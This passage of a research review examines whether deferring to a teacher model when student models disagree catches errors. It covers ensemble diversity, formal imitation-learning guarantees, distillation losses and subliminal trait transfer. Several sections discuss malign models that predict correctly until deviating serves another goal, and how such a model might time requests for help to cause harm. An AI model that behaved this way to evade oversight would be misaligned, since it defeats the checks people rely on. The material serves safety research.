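| Unfamiliar photographs | Ordinary ensemble, mutual information | Ordinary ensemble, credal score | Different shifts, credal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.925 |

The figures are AUROCs. A little over half of each gain came from the new score, which works on an existing ensemble without retraining. The new training also raised accuracy on familiar photographs from 95.7% to 96.4% and took about 5% longer.

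Wang and colleagues also tested deferral directly, on tissue images from clinics and scanners that were absent from the training data. They rejected the most uncertain images first, and their ensemble had the highest accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. An earlier method that assumed the same shift for every member became less accurate as it rejected more images.

The hardest examples may simply be mislabeled. When Wang and colleagues made a tenth of the training labels wrong at random, their ensembles of five had an AUROC of 0.922 for detecting photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.874 for an ordinary ensemble with the credal score. They explain that random errors produce erratic losses, so training doesn't keep selecting the same bad examples. However, a teacher's systematic mistakes could produce consistently high losses, and students that focus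 on hard examples might learn those mistakes especially well.

The method also needs some training examples that break the misleading pattern. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, giving more weight to hard examples will not reveal that the background can mislead.

### What extra disagreement costs

Forcing students to differ can make an accurate ensemble worse. Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles with penalties that either encouraged or discouraged different predictions on the training data. Encouraging differences improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of those of large ones. With three larger networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest penalty. Large networks are right and confident about most inputs, so changing their answers can gain little. The penalty increased disagreement mostly on inputs that an ordinary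 ensemble already got right, which a deferral system would send to the teacher unnecessarily.

D-BAT and DivDis partly avoid this problem because they ask for disagreement only on a separate set of inputs. Jain and colleagues' penalty covers the whole input space, but they use held-out accuracy to limit its strength. Whether encouraging disagreement helps also depends on the task. Abe and colleagues found that large networks with numerical outputs could benefit from it, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports that when human annotators disagree about the labels, the structure of their disagreement determines whether to encourage or suppress differences among members.

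Students may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the right answer. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if it is easier to tell the unlabelled inputs from the training data than to learn a second cue. If the clinic's archive came from a web form and its new messages come from a phone app, the second student could learn to contradict the first whenever a message seems to come from the app. The clinic's engineers could detect this with a few labels. Lee and colleagues labelled the inputs on which the heads differed most, using 16 labels in most experiments. The clinic gets such labels from the teacher whenever it defers a message, so its engineers could drop a student that is usually wrong when it disagrees.

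Even useful disagreement means more deferral. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) describes rules based on disagreement as "defensive", because their guarantees come with a higher rejection rate. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how many errors they catch. On the clinic's original day, the students agreed on 820 messages and were wrong on 20 of them, so sending agreed messages to the teacher at random would find one error per 41 calls. If more varied students deferred 120 more messages and reduced the agreed errors from 20 to 8, the extra calls would catch one error per 10 calls. If the agreed errors fell only to 18, catching each error would take 60 calls, and random checks would be better.

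Comparing methods at the same deferral rate avoids rewarding a method just for deferring more. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) does this with a model that predicts which laboratory experiments on DNA will succeed. It reports that skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement gave a 10.7% better success rate than skipping the 20% with the lowest confidence.

None of these methods lets a student learn a rule its model class can't express. Benoit and colleagues make the related point that choosing between students can't recover a rule that none of them learned. They could also change the unlabelled data so that one architecture learned the right rule and another did no better than chance, or the reverse. Deferral can still help when no student has learned the right rule, since two students with different wrong rules can disagree and send the input to the teacher.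 But if all the students are too small to learn a pattern that is common in the archive, a disagreement penalty can separate their similar wrong answers only by making the fit worse.

### What to vary first

None of these studies compares all the methods at the same budget and deferral rate, so any ranking is partly a judgement. An engineer with a fixed budget should probably start by training each student on the whole archive with its own seed and making each as accurate as the budget allows. The next change to try is a different base model for each student, chosen from models of similar accuracy. The choice matters because in Benoit and colleagues' experiments the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best.

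If the engineer can collect inputs on which a suspected shortcut often fails, training one more student with D-BAT or DivDis is worth trying. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from more than two students, so a large ensemble is probably unnecessary. Without such inputs, training students on different shares of the hard examples is an alternative that needs few extra resources. Because nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and numerical data, the clinic should test any change on a labelled sample of its own messages, counting the wrong answers on which the students agree while holding the deferral rate fixed.

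## Under what assumptions does deferring on disagreement give a guarantee?

Menda and colleagues tested EnsembleDAgger in simulations, which cannot rule out rare accidents. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a limit on such accidents for an idealised learner that asks its teacher for help when its models disagree. The proof assumes that one of the learner's models is exactly correct and that the learner has enough computing power to track how well every model has predicted the teacher.

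Earlier proofs about imitation, including those of Ross and colleagues, assume that the task restarts, so the learner gets a fresh start even after a serious mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their learner, the imitator, acts in one unbroken sequence of steps and keeps learning throughout. The teacher may choose between actions at random, and its choices may depend on anything that has happened so far.

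### Asking with the probability left over

The imitator works as follows:

1. Give each model of the teacher a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the teacher acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Rank the models by weight. Retain a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
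4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any retained model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
5. With the probability left over, ask the teacher to choose.

If four models have weights of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.02, the imitator keeps the first three. With an α below 0.01, it would also keep the fourth.

Suppose two retained models predict how the clinic's teacher will label a message. One gives "routine" a probability of 0.7 and "urgent" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator outputs "routine" with probability 0.6 and "urgent" with probability 0.3, and asks the teacher with probability 0.1. With only two labels, the chance of asking equals the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of "urgent".

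| Retained models' probabilities of "urgent" | Outputs "routine" | Outputs "urgent" | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.633, 0.633, 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 0 |
| 0, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitator never takes an action without asking the teacher if any retained model gives that action zero probability, as the last two rows show. If every model gives one label probability 1, the method becomes the unanimity rule. In the third row, the models agree that the label is uncertain, so the imitator picks a label at random without asking. That makes sense if the teacher labels such messages inconsistently, which is what the probabilities are meant to describe. Like mutual information, the method would fail on messages that the teacher can label but the models cannot.

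As long as the imitator retains the correct model, its probability of taking an action without asking is never higher than the teacher's. The teacher may also choose that action when asked, which raises the total probability slightly. If the first model in the two-model example is correct, the teacher answers "urgent" 30% of the time when asked, so the overall probability of "urgent" is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.33. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the teacher in charge. If θ stays at or below 1% for 100 steps, any sequence of events in those steps is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely.

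That calculation assumes the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the teacher chose the action. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption fairness.

### How often the imitator asks

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step *t*, |*A*| the number of possible actions, and *w* the correct model's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected total of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ *K*, where *K* = |*A*| (24/*w* + 12) / α³

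Because the total is finite even over an endless run, the imitator must defer less and less often, though it may never stop completely. For example, if it deferred with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to only 2.6. It would defer about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in the first million, so the deferral rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The theorem also implies that the expected number of deferrals in *T* steps is at most *K*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3), so a run a thousand times as long raises this limit only a hundredfold.

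A low deferral rate would be no comfort if the imitator had discarded the correct model. A second theorem limits that risk:

P(the imitator always retains the correct model) ≥ 1 − α/*w*

With ten equally weighted models and α = 0.001, this probability is at least 99%. Reducing α to 0.0001 raises it to 99.9% but makes *K* a thousand times larger. Doubling the number of equally weighted models halves *w*, so an engineer must also halve α to keep the same protection. Together these changes make *K* about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

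One suggestion is to let the teacher act for a while at the start, which usually raises the correct model's weight before the imitator takes over. But to set α, an engineer still has to estimate the weight of a model that nobody has identified, without a general method for doing so.

### Events that the teacher would rarely cause

The theorem about accidents compares the imitator with a teacher who acts the whole time. Let *p* be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps under the teacher, and let *M* = *t*²*K*. If the setting is fair, then

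P(the event happens and the imitator always retains the correct model) ≤ *M* / (ln(*M*/27*p*) − 3 ln ln(1 + (*M*/*p*)^(1/3)/3))³

As *p* falls towards zero, the denominator grows, so the bound also falls towards zero. Adding α/*w* covers the chance that the imitator loses the correct model. While the imitator retains that model, it cannot cause the event if the teacher never would.

The bound is far too loose to use for events that are merely very unlikely. With two actions, ten equally weighted models, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it drops below 100% only when *p* is less than about 1 in 10³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. The factor of 1 + θ gives a much better limit when the imitator rarely defers.

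The theorem adds a guarantee that holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier proofs put a maximum on the harm from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues object to that maximum because people keep the worst events extremely unlikely for good reason, so raising an event's chance from one in a billion to 1% could matter much more than raising another's from 1% to 2%.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small invented problem. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she decides which of four features the restaurant should have, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The 12 unknown probabilities have three possible values each, which gives 531,441 possible models of the employee.

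A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. A client who always wants a star will quit after a single recommendation without one. The employee hardly ever loses a client, and the question is whether the imitator can take over most of her work without doing worse.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. About 12,300 of the steps involved a client request and so needed a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on roughly one in 25 of those.

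The imitator remained cautious even after it had learned a lot. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave a particular combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.22. Other retained models gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the probability that the imitator would choose it without asking was only 0.11.

This performance is much better than the theorem guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, *K* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the total of θₜ³ over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 even if the imitator always asks. The bound on the risk of losing the correct model is more useful here, at about five in a billion. The test satisfies the proof's main assumption by design, because the employee's true preferences are among the 531,441 possibilities.

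### When each answer rules out only one model

The models of the travel agent make different predictions about most recommendations, so each answer is evidence against many of them. Paul Christiano described a much harder case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen's post announcing the result.

Suppose there are a million models, one of them correct, and a million decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single wrong model disagrees with all the rest. The learner always sees one model against 999,999 and can't tell whether the model that disagrees is the correct one, so it has to ask every time. The number of requests therefore grows in proportion to 1/*w*, where *w* is the correct model's starting weight. Christiano thought that an exact model of a person would probably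 have a starting weight below 1 in 2^(100 trillion).

Cohen agreed with the conclusion but called the situation preposterous in the real world, arguing that most wrong models would make early and obvious mistakes. If every answer eliminated half the models, 20 answers would reduce a million models to one. Christiano replied that this fast elimination must end if any of the models are competent and malign, meaning that they predict the teacher correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some other goal.

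Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed asking less often by ignoring small amounts of dissent. Her sketch assumes there are two actions and that every model makes definite predictions. It also assumes that malign models have a combined starting weight of at most ε, and that the correct model has a weight of at least δ. The learner discards every model below δ. It then takes the action with more weight if the lead exceeds ε or if no remaining model opposes that action. Otherwise, it asks. Removing every malign model would not erase a lead of more than ε.

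The number of requests is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If malign models have at most 1% of the weight (ε) and the correct model has at least 0.01% (δ), the method needs about 107 requests. A unanimity rule could need nearly 10,000 requests with 10,000 equally weighted models. Christiano accepted the argument when the teacher doesn't act at random, but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean this method also needs far too many requests.

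### Avoiding catastrophe without a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when it is possible for a learner to avoid irreparable mistakes with limited help. At each step, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who serves as the teacher. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe that the learner never observes. The learner aims to make its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of these probabilities, nearly as high as the mentor's.

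Most theory of online learning aims only for a low average error. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps has an error rate of 1%, and the rate may keep falling as the run gets longer. But if each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has a 0.6% chance of getting through all 100 without one.

Plaut and colleagues replace the posterior over models with an assumption about similar inputs, called local generalization. They assume that using the mentor's action for one input on another lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. With *L* = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, the added risk is at most one percentage point. The distance can be based on something other than wording. For the assumption to hold, it would need to put "the chest pain has gone" and "the chest pain hasn't gone" far apart, even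 though they are almost identical as text. The learner doesn't have to be given the distance measure.

Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be anything that satisfies this assumption, a learner whose deferral rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. This holds for any rule for deciding when to ask, including rules based on disagreement.

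The second result is that both the deferral rate and the added risk of catastrophe can fall to zero as the run gets longer, if the learner knows a suitable class that contains the mentor's policy. One of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is roughly the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even when it sees the correct answer after each one.
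- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are "smoothed", which means that the adversary can choose only a distribution of inputs and cannot concentrate it too heavily in any small region.

Thresholds on a line show why the second condition is useful. Their VC dimension is 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing an input in the middle of the remaining gap and declaring the learner's answer wrong. If the probability of drawing an input from any region is at most, say, ten times what it would be under a uniform distribution, the adversary can't keep choosing inputs from an ever narrower gap.

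The negative result is consistent with that of Cohen and colleagues, because Plaut and colleagues require a single limit on queries that holds for every possible teacher. Cohen and colleagues' imitator queries the teacher less and less often, whichever model on its list is correct, but the limit on its queries depends on that model's starting weight. On an infinite list, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so no single limit covers every possible teacher.

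### Replacing the posterior with neural networks

Abram Demski made the most detailed criticism of the Bayesian approach. His *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) discusses a general version that he calls the consensus algorithm, which keeps a set of leading models, perhaps 100, and requests feedback unless they agree. If at least one of them is correct and has no harmful aim, the malign models can't choose the output, because they can only match the correct prediction or force a request for feedback by disagreeing.

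Demski gives several reasons to doubt that this would work in practice, and Cohen answers them in the comments. Two of the objections are about neural networks rather than the theorem.

Using 100 networks takes about 100 times as much computation as using one. Demski estimates that if one training run in ten produced a safe model, about ten runs would give a high chance of getting one, and that a success rate of 0.01% would require about 10,000. These figures are optimistic, because with independent runs each ensemble would have only about a 65% chance of containing a safe model. Reaching 95% would take 29 runs in the first case and about 30,000 in the second.

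Cohen replied that any idealised method for finding the most probable model also has to consider many others, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra work. Demski answered that neural network training adjusts one model step by step and never compares a list of complete alternatives. Saving earlier versions from the same run would not help much, because they would be similar to the final model and mostly worse. Demski seems right about this. Cohen accepted that adapting the method to neural networks could be hard, and described the task as finding a way to extract diverse models from a network.

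The other practical objection is that repeated training runs may all fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training method always produces safe models, and otherwise it never does. The chance of getting at least one safe model is then 10%, whether the method is run once or a thousand times. Demski expects the real situation to be closer to this than to one where runs fail independently. The correlated errors of Hossain and colleagues' two Qwen judges support this view, although they don't show how often separate runs would produce the same harmful aim. Cohen also said that training enormous numbers of networks from different starting weights probably wouldn't help much. He expected any search powerful enough to produce general intelligence to consider varied hypotheses along the way. Demski asked how anyone would check for consensus among hypotheses inside a single network,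 and the exchange did not produce a method.

### Whether a sound model stays among the leaders

Demski's objection about the correct model challenges the theorem's realizability assumption. He doubts that any model an engineer could find would predict a person best in every situation. One model might happen to predict someone's taste in flowers correctly, and another her taste in butter. If butter then became important, the first model could lose so much weight that it dropped off the list. If it was the only sound model on the list, the remaining malign models could agree on a harmful action, and the learner would not ask.

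Cohen first answered that the theorem already covers bad luck, because the limit of α/*w* applies to the whole run, however long, so the danger does not build up with each step. That is correct if the true model is in the class. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he argues that the class can in principle contain the true model because the imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. Demski replied that a list containing an exact copy of his brain would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ models. Cohen agreed that nobody could compute every hypothesis simpler than a brain. His argument about size also doesn't apply to the clinic's students, which are much smaller than their teacher.

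If none of its models is correct, the imitator can settle permanently on a wrong one. Suppose the teacher chooses between two actions equally often, and the imitator has only two models, which give the first action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At first, the imitator queries the teacher on a fifth of steps. Each answer is equally likely to favor either model, and it multiplies that model's weight relative to the other's by 1.5. With equal starting weights and α = 0.001, the imitator discards one model after an average of 324 answers, or about 1,620 steps. With only one model left, there can be no disagreement, so the imitator never queries the teacher again. Because it learns only from the teacher's actions, it never corrects the error.

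Cohen accepted that rankings can keep changing if the correct model is missing, but he doubted that this would happen in an intelligent system that could generate new hypotheses. If such a system needed to know about both flowers and butter, it could combine the two models. He also argued that each lucky guess should have a sound version as well as a malign one, so what matters is the total weight of each kind. Demski wasn't sure about this and asked for more detail. Neither offered a proof that works without the correct model.

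### Whether a bad model could exploit the request

The objection Demski considered decisive is that malign models would still influence when the system asks for help. A model could disagree with the others just as a self-driving car needed to make a difficult manoeuvre, leaving a surprised person to take over. More generally, any request for help affects the world, and a sufficiently clever model might find a moment when that effect would be disastrous.

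Cohen answered that the imitator learns to do what the person would do after a sudden handover. If the person would crash, a correct model predicts the crash, and the imitator will crash whether or not it asks. This supports the comparison with the teacher, but matching a startled driver is a weak guarantee of safety. Cohen therefore suggested warning the person a few steps in advance, so they could start steering in a simulator before taking control of the car. This would cause more false alarms, but a small team could supervise many cars.

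He also argued that the timing of one request conveys very little information, since choosing one step out of a million conveys about 20 bits, and that a malign model that forces a request by making a wrong prediction is dropped from the list. To make the timing harder to control, he proposed adding a one-in-a-million chance of asking at every step. That change would also let an imitator with only one remaining model receive occasional corrections, if it kept the discarded models in case their weights recovered.

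A probabilistic model could force more than one request, though. If it gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.5 where the correct model gives 0.9, its weight relative to the correct model falls by only 44%. Cohen is probably right that 20 bits would rarely be enough to cause a disaster, but he doesn't prove it, and Demski was unwilling to leave a capable adversary any channel.

The theorem doesn't resolve this dispute because the fairness assumption excludes harm caused by the request itself. At the clinic, the teacher takes minutes to assess a message, so each request delays the patient's label. If a delay could harm someone with chest pain, the clinic would need to limit that risk separately, even if the teacher always gave the right answer.

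## Which failures of distilled policies does disagreement miss?

If all the students share the cause of a failure, they will probably agree on the wrong answer, so disagreement won't reveal the failure. The clinic's students are all small and share an archive, a teacher and perhaps a base model. Each of these shared features can lead to a different kind of failure.

| Cause | Example | Students | Teacher |
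|---|---|---|---|
| The archive leaves the case open | Bleeding gums, and an appointment to move | Usually disagree | Probably right |
| No student has learned a rare exception | A heart attack described calmly | Agree on "routine" | Right |
| The teacher is wrong | Headache and blurred vision late in pregnancy, which the teacher labels "routine" | Agree on "routine" | Wrong |
| A trait has passed from the teacher to the students | Replies that favour one pharmacy, although the training data never mention it | May agree if they share a base model | Has the same trait |

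Deferral works as intended on the message about bleeding gums. The teacher would also correct the label in the heart attack case, but the system never calls it because the students agree. In the last two cases, calling the teacher would not help.

### Rare exceptions that every student loses

A man writes that his jaw has ached since breakfast and he is sweating a little, and asks whether a doctor might have time next week. The teacher labels this "urgent", but nearly every other message written this calmly is routine. If one message in 5,000 is like his, a student that fails to learn the exception loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Small students trained the same way will probably all fail to learn it, so they will agree on "routine" and their disagreement won't flag the message.

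Early evidence for such losses comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by removing most of its weights. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared the majority labels of 30 networks at each level of pruning with those of 30 unpruned networks. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%, but changed the majority label on 10.3% of the images. These images were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified 40% of a sample correctly. People who examined a sample judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

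The losses were also uneven across classes. With half the weights removed, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 170 of the 1,000 classes did significantly better or worse than that average change would predict.

The 10.3% probably overstates the effect of pruning. Storing the weights at lower precision barely changed accuracy but changed the majority label on 4% of images, perhaps because many of the votes were close. The pruned networks may also disagree with each other even when their majority label is new. If 16 of the 30 output a new label and 14 keep the old one, two chosen at random will disagree about half the time. Hooker and colleagues therefore show which images compression harms, but not how many of those images an ensemble would fail to defer.

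Distillation has similarly uneven effects. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compared students with their teachers on ImageNet and found that accuracy changed significantly on 184 to 397 classes, after allowing for the difference in overall accuracy. The number depended on the models and on how much the researchers softened the teacher's probabilities.

Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student can match its teacher's score but lose the teacher's ability to handle rare cases or to tell when to defer. For example, one test of distilled code models changed programs in ways that should not affect the models' answers, and found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

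*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests shared losses in language models more directly, using memorised text. It compares three 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on a million web passages with three students of the same size, distilled from a 12-billion-parameter teacher on the same passages. A model had memorised a passage if, given the first 50 tokens, it produced the next 50 exactly. All three ordinary models had memorised 494 passages that none of the students had.

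The ordinary models were just as small, so it was distillation that removed the same rare items from every student. Forgetting web text is often desirable because the text may contain private information. The students may also have continued the forgotten passages in different ways, which a deferral rule could detect. The clinic's students have only two labels to choose from, so they can't differ in this way when they all lose an exception.

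It is unclear whether mixing base models would help. Borkar and colleagues found that models from three families memorised entirely different passages, so one student might keep what another lost. But Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* that image classifiers of different designs tended to learn and then forget the same examples during training. The calm heart attack case is more like a hard photograph than a memorised passage, so the image-classifier result is probably the better guide.

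### Mistakes that come from the teacher

Suppose the teacher labels every message about headaches and blurred vision in late pregnancy "routine", although these can be signs of a dangerous condition. This pattern is simple and has no exceptions, so the students will probably all learn it.

Students are less likely to copy a teacher's isolated quirks. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, the large teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small models had not, and students trained on its probabilities for each token picked up only 18 of them. Students trained on text the teacher wrote picked up 2.7 times as many passages specific to the teacher, though still few.

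For classifiers, learning from the teacher's final answers seems to have the opposite effect. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested whether distillation pulls a student towards its own teacher's decisions and away from another teacher's. The two teachers differed only in their random seeds. Students trained on a teacher's probabilities shifted towards that teacher by about 0.02, where 0 means no pull, while a student trained only on a teacher's labels showed no shift. A label conveys much less about a teacher than a page of its writing, which may explain the difference.

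In a similar comparison, Stanton and colleagues distilled image classifiers from one teacher and measured how often these students agreed with a second, separately trained teacher. They often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement between a student and its teacher therefore comes from both having learned the task.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students also never matched their teachers completely, although closer matches went with larger gains from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between how closely a student matched its teacher and how well it performed.

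The clinic could look for the teacher's consistent mistakes by training one student on labels from another source, such as nurses' decisions. That student might output "urgent" for the pregnant patient, while the others output "routine". But the usual rule would then defer the message to the teacher, which would repeat its mistake. The clinic would have to send such disagreements to a nurse instead.

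### Students of one teacher may be more alike

Training on a teacher's outputs can reduce disagreement even where the teacher is right. Suppose the true waiting times in the archive scatter around a straight line, and each student fits a line to its own random sample. These lines differ because the scatter differs between samples. Now suppose the teacher first fits one line to the whole archive and replaces every waiting time with its own prediction. Every point then lies on the teacher's line, so all the students recover that same line and have no disagreement, even if a straight line is the wrong shape.

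Cui and Pei (2026) prove this for linear models in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* With small neural networks, students trained on different samples of a teacher's outputs still varied, but when the samples were small, they varied less than students trained on samples of the true answers.

Cui and Pei also distilled 20 copies of a small language model from the same starting weights and the same teacher outputs. The copies were almost equally similar to the teacher. In a separate test, slightly changing the starting weights made the students vary much more, but it could also make them match the teacher less well. These results are weaker evidence of agreement among the students than they appear, because Cui and Pei measured each student's similarity to the teacher, and two students can be equally similar to the teacher but still differ from each other. The models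 were also from the GPT-2 generation, which is far less capable than current models.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) provides indirect evidence for image classifiers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks on true labels and distilled ten more from an ensemble's averaged probabilities. Averaging networks' predictions should help more if the networks make different errors. With one design on CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9% for the ordinary networks, but only from 73.6% to 75.6% for the distilled ones. For all six designs they tested, the gain was less than half as large after distillation.

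Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by supposing that many photographs contain several separate cues to the right label. A network trained on true labels learns only some of the cues, and its random seed affects which ones. The ensemble's probabilities reflect most of the cues, so each student trained on them learns most of the cues too. These students are more accurate but differ less from one another, so disagreement probably exposes a smaller share of their remaining errors.

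The effect may be smaller at the clinic, where the students learn only labels and have a single teacher. None of these experiments counted the errors the students agreed on at a fixed deferral rate, so they don't show how many more errors disagreement would miss.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that its training data never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. The researcher tells a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then asks it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on those numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

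Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, even if the outputs concern something other than what that change was about. Cloud and colleagues found no comparable transfer between models with different starting weights.

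Several later experiments also found little or no transfer between base models:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
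- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and concluded that no transfer occurred.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters improved a student from its own base model through answers to unrelated questions. A student from another base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

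Tang and colleagues show that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model. When they trained students on number sequences, 97% of those that shared the teacher's base model became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any control student had. Among these, the typical rise in probability was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19% exceeded every control student, and the typical rise was under one percentage point.

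They also tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's sequences with random numbers, each appearing about as often as in the teacher's output. In small Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so a slight excess of certain numbers can be enough. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

Students from different base models might therefore expose a trait that students from one base model would share. This is an inference from the rates above, since none of these studies tested it with a deferral rule. If students answer independently, two Qwen students that each name cats in 57% to 80% of their answers will both name cats between a third and two thirds of the time. If one is replaced by a Llama student that names cats 3% of the time, both will name cats only about 2% of the time. The system would defer most of the other questions to the teacher, but the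 teacher prefers cats too, so its answers would not correct the trait. An engineer would have to notice the pattern in the disagreements.

Mixing base models is a weaker safeguard when the training data contain more information about the teacher. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which a trait passed from one model family to another through ordinary prose. If the clinic trained its students on the teacher's written assessments, a student built on another developer's base model might acquire the trait. The risk is probably lower if the students train only on the labels "routine" and "urgent", which contain much less information.

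### Checking the inputs on which students agree

The direct way to find errors that escape deferral is to send the teacher a random sample of the messages on which the students agree. Let *p* be the share of these messages on which the teacher would give a different label. The chance of finding no mismatch in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If *n* checks find no mismatch, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below about 3/*n*. The students agree on 820 messages a day, and checking 5% of them takes 41 calls to the teacher, on top of the 180 deferrals.

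| Upper limit on the mismatch rate | Checks needed, with no mismatch | Time at 41 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 years |

A single mismatch raises the last requirement from about 30,000 checks to about 47,000. The clinic would also have to restart the checks if it retrained the students or if the mix of messages changed, which is likely over two years. Random checks are good at measuring common failures but slow to find rare ones. If calmly worded messages about heart attacks make up one message in 5,000, the clinic receives one every five days. Checking 5% of the messages on which the students agree would find one about every 100 days, and 19 others would get through in that time.

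The clinic can find dangerous errors sooner by checking some kinds of messages more often. Suppose a tenth of the agreed messages mention the chest, jaw, arm or breathing. If 3,000 random checks within this group find no mismatch, the rate there is below 1 in 1,000, so mismatches in this group make up less than 1 in 10,000 of all agreed messages. The clinic would still need to check the other nine tenths, because the engineers may not have thought of the right words.

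For policies that act over many steps, the checks have to come from separate runs. Neighbouring steps in a drive look much alike, so 30,000 steps from a few drives provide much less evidence than one random step from each of 30,000 drives. A low error rate per step can also add up over a run. If a policy makes errors that the ensemble members agree on at one step in 10,000, independently at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

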